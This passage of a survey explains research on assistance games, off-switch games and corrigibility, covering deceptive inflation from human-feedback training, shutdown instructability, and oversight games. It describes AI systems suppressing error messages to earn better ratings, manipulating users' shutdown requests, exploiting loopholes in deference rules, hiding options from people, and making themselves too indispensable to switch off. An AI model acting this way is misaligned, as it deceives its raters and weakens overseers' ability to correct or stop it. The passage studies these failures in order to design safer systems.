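They explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the manual's length plays no part in the calculation. The result comes entirely from the assumption that she is more careful when she thinks more is at stake. If she instead pressed the wrong button at a fixed rate e, both documents would be worth 4(1 − e) and the robot would have no reason to prefer the summary. Whether a robot should simplify what it shows someone therefore depends on what kind of mistakes that person makes. The robot-unaware human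 who did worse after learning to recognise mildew made a different kind of mistake, which was to ignore what the robot's waiting revealed.

### How much should the robot hide?

When a robot hides something to convey what it knows, it can also deprive the human of information that only the human would have seen. Emmons and colleagues simulate this with a choice among five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product that the robot leaves visible. The robot sees the second quality of some products and never sees the first. It hides a fixed number of products, and its best policy is to hide those with the lowest expected second quality. The human then chooses by the first quality alone, with Boltzmann noise.

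They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The exact payoffs for two extreme kinds of human show the same pattern:

| Products hidden | Careful human, robot sees 0 | Careful human, robot sees 2 | Careful human, robot sees 5 | Random human, robot sees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
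| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

The careful human always picks the visible product with the highest first quality. If the robot knows nothing about the second quality, every product it hides lowers her payoff. The more it knows, the more it should hide, but even a robot that knows the second quality of all five products should leave her two or three to choose from. If it could tell her what it knew and hide nothing, her payoff would be about 1.48, higher than any in the table.

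When the human chooses at random, the robot should hide four of the five products. She still makes the final choice, but she has only one option. A robot can therefore appear to leave a decision to the human while making it for her.

### Is interference harmful when the payoff is shared?

In all these examples, interference raises the expected value of the outcome by the human's own standards. Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is inherently bad. They suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let users override it.

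That conclusion depends on the robot being right about what it hides. Suppose it wrongly believes that the only working CUDA version is incompatible and removes it from the list. The human can't correct this mistake, because she never sees the version she needs. If the robot had left the version on the list with a warning, she could have tried it anyway. The payoffs also leave out any value she places on seeing the real options. Someone might reasonably object to false labels on machines even if they led to better choices later.

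An observer would also struggle to tell why a robot is hiding something, because a robot that removes options in order to help the human may behave exactly like one that removes evidence of its own failures.

### When ratings stand in for the payoff

A robot has a different reason to hide information if its training rewards good ratings instead of good outcomes, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when raters see only part of what the system did. They assume that a rater judges behaviour by its expected value given what she believes happened. Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks to her, which may differ from how good it is.

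In the main example, a robot has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA. Stopping here is worth 1, a successful installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The robot can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the total is −4 − r, where r is how much the human minds the robot hiding the failure.

Suppose r is 5 and the installation works 80% of the time. When the rater sees no message about CUDA, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. She therefore values seeing no message at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is better than the −4 she gives a visible failure.

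| Robot's policy | True expected payoff | Expected payoff as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and log any error | 8 | 8 |
| Install and suppress any error | 7 | 8.6 |

Training therefore favours the robot that hides its errors. This happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a robot gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate its behaviour more.

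A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only 20% of the time, so trying it is worth −1 and the robot should stop after installing the drivers. If the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that silence means a hidden failure, she values silence at −5. The robot then gets a better rating by attempting the installation with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: giving up real value to stop the rater from underestimating the robot. They prove that if observations are deterministic and training on ratings produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of the two problems when compared with a truly optimal policy that training would not have chosen.

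The robot that turned on logging in the assistance game faced a similar situation and chose to reveal its failures. Its payoff depended on whether the human's experiment worked, so it gained nothing by making a failed installation look better.

The two problems would also disappear if the rater knew the robot's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, an assumption Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Such a rater would know that silence meant a hidden failure, and the average rating would match the true payoff.

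A more practical approach is to give the learning algorithm a description of what the rater can see and believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings with a simulated rater. Standard training missed the best policy in all four, while the adjusted method found it in three, once by luck, according to the paper. In the fourth, the robot still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the robot was suppressing errors, so her ratings couldn't show how much she valued each case.

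Lang and Forré (2025) develop this approach further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the designers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the evaluators' praise as evidence that people value grasping, instead of rewarding the hand for its position.

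Specifying a person's probability for every possible sequence of events would be unrealistic, so Lang and Forré represent her beliefs as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and how strongly she thinks each is present. They suggest estimating these beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. They also give a condition under which her ratings are enough to work out what she values. Among other things, it requires that if a bad feature can occur, she sometimes believes it is present. If she never does, her ratings may not reveal how much she minds it.

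## What do these results imply for building systems that accept correction?

A designer can leave a robot unsure of what the human wants, so that it defers whenever the human's decision is likely to improve the result. Alternatively, the designer can require the robot to defer regardless of what it believes.

A robot that defers because it is uncertain waits when waiting helps and otherwise acts. It also has its own reason to keep the human informed, like the robot that turned on logging before installing CUDA. A rule gives the robot no such reason, and if its task would go better without the rule, it gains from exploiting any gap in the wording. For example, a robot that has to "give the owner a chance to object" might announce its plan at three in the morning, wait ten seconds and carry on.

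A robot that defers because it is uncertain what a human wants stops deferring when she makes too many mistakes, when waiting for her would lose too much value, or when it has learned everything she could tell it (the problem of fully updated deference). It can also stop because its model of her is wrong. A rule requiring the robot to accept correction would, if it works, hold in all of these cases.

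A rule can also protect something the payoff leaves out. Garber and colleagues give the example of a human who objects to a robot running code without permission. A designer who can't quantify that harm may still be able to judge whether it probably exceeds the payoff lost by following the rule.

### What it means for the human to be in control

A rule must state precisely what the robot has to do. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) provides several such statements, using the example of a chatbot trained to keep a user talking. The chatbot first shapes the conversation, which may affect whether the user asks it to stop. It then responds to her request, which it could disobey by opening a new chat window.

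The chatbot is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the chatbot, and any other agents it has created, are off. The "do" means that the condition covers requests she could make, even in situations where she never would.

Obeying shutdown requests doesn't help if the agent can talk the human out of making them. Carey and Everitt therefore define a vigilant human as one who requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with the agent shut down. She may also request it when she doesn't need to. An agent could still avoid being shut down by a vigilant human if it made itself so indispensable that turning it off would be a disaster. To rule this out, they require the agent to be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would have an expected payoff of at least 0.

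An agent has shutdown instructability if it is obedient, cautious and makes sure that the human is vigilant. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the agent obeys. The expected payoff is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, which is never negative because the agent is cautious.

This guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of the best result. Suppose the crate robot is 80% confident that the cables are for recycling, and its owner stops every bad removal but also 30% of good ones. She is vigilant, but waiting for her is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6, while acting at once is worth 6. A robot that maximises expected payoff therefore bypasses her, whereas the instructable robot waits and gives up 0.4.

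An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human would be better off if it did, given what she knows, whether or not she asks. Every instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but a shutdown-aligned agent may ignore her requests. Suppose the user is equally likely to find the conversation worth 1 or −1. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate her and stops on request has an expected payoff of 1/2. Another chatbot tricks her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It also stops exactly when it should, so its expected payoff is the same.

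The difference appears if she comes to care only about being obeyed. The second chatbot still does the opposite of what she asks, for a payoff of −1, when shutting down would be worth 0. Carey and Everitt call an agent obstructive if a change in what the human wants, and in how she behaves as a result, could make running it worse than shutting it down. They prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves her vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance; shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee this.

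Uncertainty can connect the two properties. Suppose a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent can always turn itself off but doesn't always do so. If it can never rule out that a request to stop is right, and can never rule out that a human who isn't vigilant has missed a reason to stop it, then it has to keep the human vigilant and obey every stop request she actually makes. Carey and Everitt call this weak shutdown instructability, because it doesn't cover requests she could make but never does.

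### Which algorithms provide it

Carey and Everitt examine three existing algorithms and propose a fourth:

| Algorithm | What it guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Indifference keeps the human vigilant, the agent can still obey when the request comes, and shutdown never has a negative expected payoff |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The best plan is cautious and keeps the human vigilant, and some plan is obedient |
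| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | Shutdown alignment | The agent knows the human's preferences and observations, controls its own shutdown, and never gets an unnecessary request |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some plan meets all three requirements, and the designer can specify them |

Utility indifference compensates the agent for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down, so it has no reason to avoid or seek a shutdown request. But the agent makes its early plans as if no request will come, and it may create other agents that ignore such requests. Causal indifference makes the agent prepare for either case while ignoring its own influence on whether a request comes. The agent therefore keeps its ability to obey, but it has no reason to make sure the human is well informed.

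An agent that knows the human's preferences and everything she observes has nothing to learn from her, so her observations are redundant in Garber and colleagues' sense. Under the conditions for CIRL, such an agent is guaranteed to shut down when it should, but it doesn't have to leave the decision to her.

Constrained optimisation lets the agent pursue any reward as long as it is obedient, cautious and keeps the human vigilant. But vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true payoff, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could write that payoff down could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising large and irreversible effects. These might fall short, because the theorem requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1.

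Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents.

### Putting deference ahead of the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a rule for accepting correction, usually called corrigibility, into the robot's objective. It uses Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, but also lets the robot send the human a message. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five separate scores, which are, in order of priority, waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait.

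Suppose task payoffs lie between −10 and 10, and the impact score is either 0 or −1. Weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. On the term weighted 43, waiting scores 1 and acting or switching off scores −1, so changing from acting to waiting adds 2 × 43 = 86. The change could lose at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 20 on the task, a total of 85, so the robot always waits.

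This holds whatever either player has observed and however many mistakes the human makes. Giving her more information can't make the robot wait less, although it did in the three-version game. The theorem holds because the robot is rewarded for waiting, so it doesn't show that waiting serves the human. In one of Nayebi's examples, going ahead is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1, but the human approves everything. The robot waits, gets her approval and takes the harmful action. If the human is vigilant and shutdown has an expected payoff of at least 0, Carey and Everitt's result applies, so the expected task payoff can't be negative.

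Nayebi doesn't measure how much the rule reduces task performance, but the earlier games give some idea. If the crate robot is 99% sure and its owner presses the wrong button 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.8. In the file deletion game, always waiting in silence lowers the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1, but the robot can raise it above 7/4 by naming the code first, provided the human understands the message.

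The rule also stops the robot from switching itself off. In the garden example, suppose the owner can recognise only seedlings. A robot with spray B should switch itself off, but the rule makes it offer to spray. If it can't tell her which spray it has, she approves whenever the plant is grown, and the expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

Learned scores would contain errors. For a single step, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3. The theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation, but the paper's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, which is an average. A robot whose scores are accurate in ordinary use could still fail in a rare case where someone needs to stop it.

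Over many steps, the guarantee becomes much weaker. The robot might skip waiting now if that led to higher scores later, so the margin in favour of waiting has to exceed anything later rounds could offer. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if the discount factor, γ, is below a limit of at most 1/3, and proposes limiting the size of rewards when it is higher. The true limit is lower, because the future rewards include all four safety scores, and the three with higher priority must each have a greater weight than low impact does. For the low-impact margin to exceed them all, γ has to be below 1/9, so a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of one now. The proof doesn't show how limiting rewards would shrink the future total without also shrinking the margin.

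Errors also add up quickly. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the upper bound on the probability of failure includes a factor of about 1.1 billion. The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is informative only if the robot's worst expected task payoff is at least as high as the largest payoff the task allows, a condition few real tasks would meet.

If the robot creates other agents, they have to inherit the same five scores. Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites them, and proves that no program can determine for every possible agent whether that agent will ever break the rules. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the proposed check runs simulations and could miss a violation that happens in one run out of a million.

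### When more autonomy does the human no harm

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets the agent and the human learn when deference is worthwhile. At each step, the agent's existing policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses either to play, which means taking that action, or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she oversees. Asking is therefore a way of deferring, and the agent can always avoid correction by not asking.

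Their main result applies to Markov potential games, in which the two players' incentives are linked by a shared function Φ. Each player's expected payoff is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy:

V_agent = Φ + (a term set by the human's policy)

V_human = Φ + (a term set by the agent's policy).

Suppose the agent stops asking in one situation and expects a higher payoff as a result. The human's policy hasn't changed, so the whole gain must come from Φ, which is also part of her payoff. She can lose only through the other term in her payoff. Overman and Bayati therefore assume that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. Under that assumption, a change towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human.

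The added assumption rules out the kind of harm Garber and colleagues warn about. For example, suppose clearing the hallway without asking raises Φ by 2, but the owner values being asked at 3 and the robot's payoff doesn't include that value. The robot then gains 2 by not asking, even though the owner has a net loss of 1.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the players identical payoffs, but then the theorem implies only that anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the other's. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 20 when κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99.

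For their experiments, Overman and Bayati use a shared payoff that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. They prove that if a safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, in the sense that neither player can improve on it alone while staying safe. But the players could also settle on an unsafe pair. Their grid-world experiment has a penalty of 50 for entering lava and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. At a single step next to lava, ignoring what happens later, the shared payoffs are:

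| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing are only useful together, so if the agent never asks and the human never oversees, neither has a reason to change alone, even though the agent walks into the lava. The players can easily get out of this situation while they are still experimenting, because asking becomes worthwhile once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time.

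In the experiment, the agent had learned its route before the lava appeared, and the route crossed the lava in three places. The simulated human knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not where the goal was, so she corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. At first, both players intervened about half the time. After training, they intervened on 28.2% of steps, and the agent reached the goal without touching lava.

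The larger experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. Averaged over ten training runs, they behaved as follows on scenarios held back from training:

| Situation | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
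|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These results show that two models can learn to coordinate from a shared reward. They provide little evidence about human supervisors, who might overlook a problem or stop paying attention. The scenarios also assume that asking and overseeing together always prevent the harm.

### Can assistance games work at a larger scale?

The results on deference matter more to designers if assistance games of a realistic size can be solved, and Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building assistant suggests that they can be, at least approximately. However, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, built 0% of the house. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Extra tuning raised the figure only to 7%.

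AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. Simulating the assistant's task this way requires predicting the reward and the next state, both of which depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and uses these predictions to plan. Working with the same simulated human as the PPO assistant, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house.

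The choice of simulated human matters too, because the assistant learns to respond to how that human behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people do, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The model they chose, which combines imitation with planning, needed 245 actions to build alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

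Real people then tested the assistants. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitation-trained assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1, and the expert human 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

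Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This is learning from evidence, not deference. The assistant never has to wait for approval, nobody can switch it off, and a wrong block takes only one action to remove. A test of deference would need a move that stops the assistant and a model of when people use it. It would also need some irreversible mistakes, because waiting matters most when a mistake can't be undone.

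To help PPO in the game, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

### Questions for a designer

The file deletion game shows how a designer might compare rules. The table gives the expected payoff of four designs when waiting carries no penalty and the human makes no mistakes, when each wait lowers the payoff by 0.6, and when she presses the wrong button 10% of the time.

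| Design | Free waiting, no mistakes | Waiting costs 0.6 | Wrong button 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot may act, wait or switch off | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| The robot may wait or switch off | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The robot always waits and says nothing | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| The robot names the code and always waits | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.65 |

The designer first needs to know what information the robot and the human each have. Here, requiring a silent robot to wait makes the results much worse, because the robot has information that would change the human's decision. A robot that must wait but names the code does better than a silent one that is free to act. Before relaxing the rule, it is therefore worth checking whether the robot could tell the human what she is missing. If it has no relevant information that she lacks, the redundancy theorem implies that requiring it to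 wait does not make the results worse, as long as the delay itself does no harm and she makes no mistakes.

The penalty for stopping to ask a question can reverse this ranking. Naming the code and always waiting is better than leaving the robot free to act, but only if the penalty for each wait is less than 0.5. A designer could estimate the penalty from the time people spend answering and the delay to other work. If the estimate is too low, the robot will interrupt too often, and if it is too high, the robot will act when it should have waited. Overestimating is usually worse if some mistakes are irreversible.

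The designer also needs to find out what people conclude when the robot waits. Suppose a crash is worth −2 instead of −5, and the human is used to a robot that waits only with modern code. She stops it on version 1.0 and lets it proceed on version 2.0. An update then makes the robot wait every time, without naming the code. If she keeps her old habit, the expected payoff is 1. If she knows about the change, she lets the code run on both versions, which raises the expected payoff to 5/4. A designer who changes when a robot waits should therefore tell the people who use it, even if the change makes the robot more deferential.
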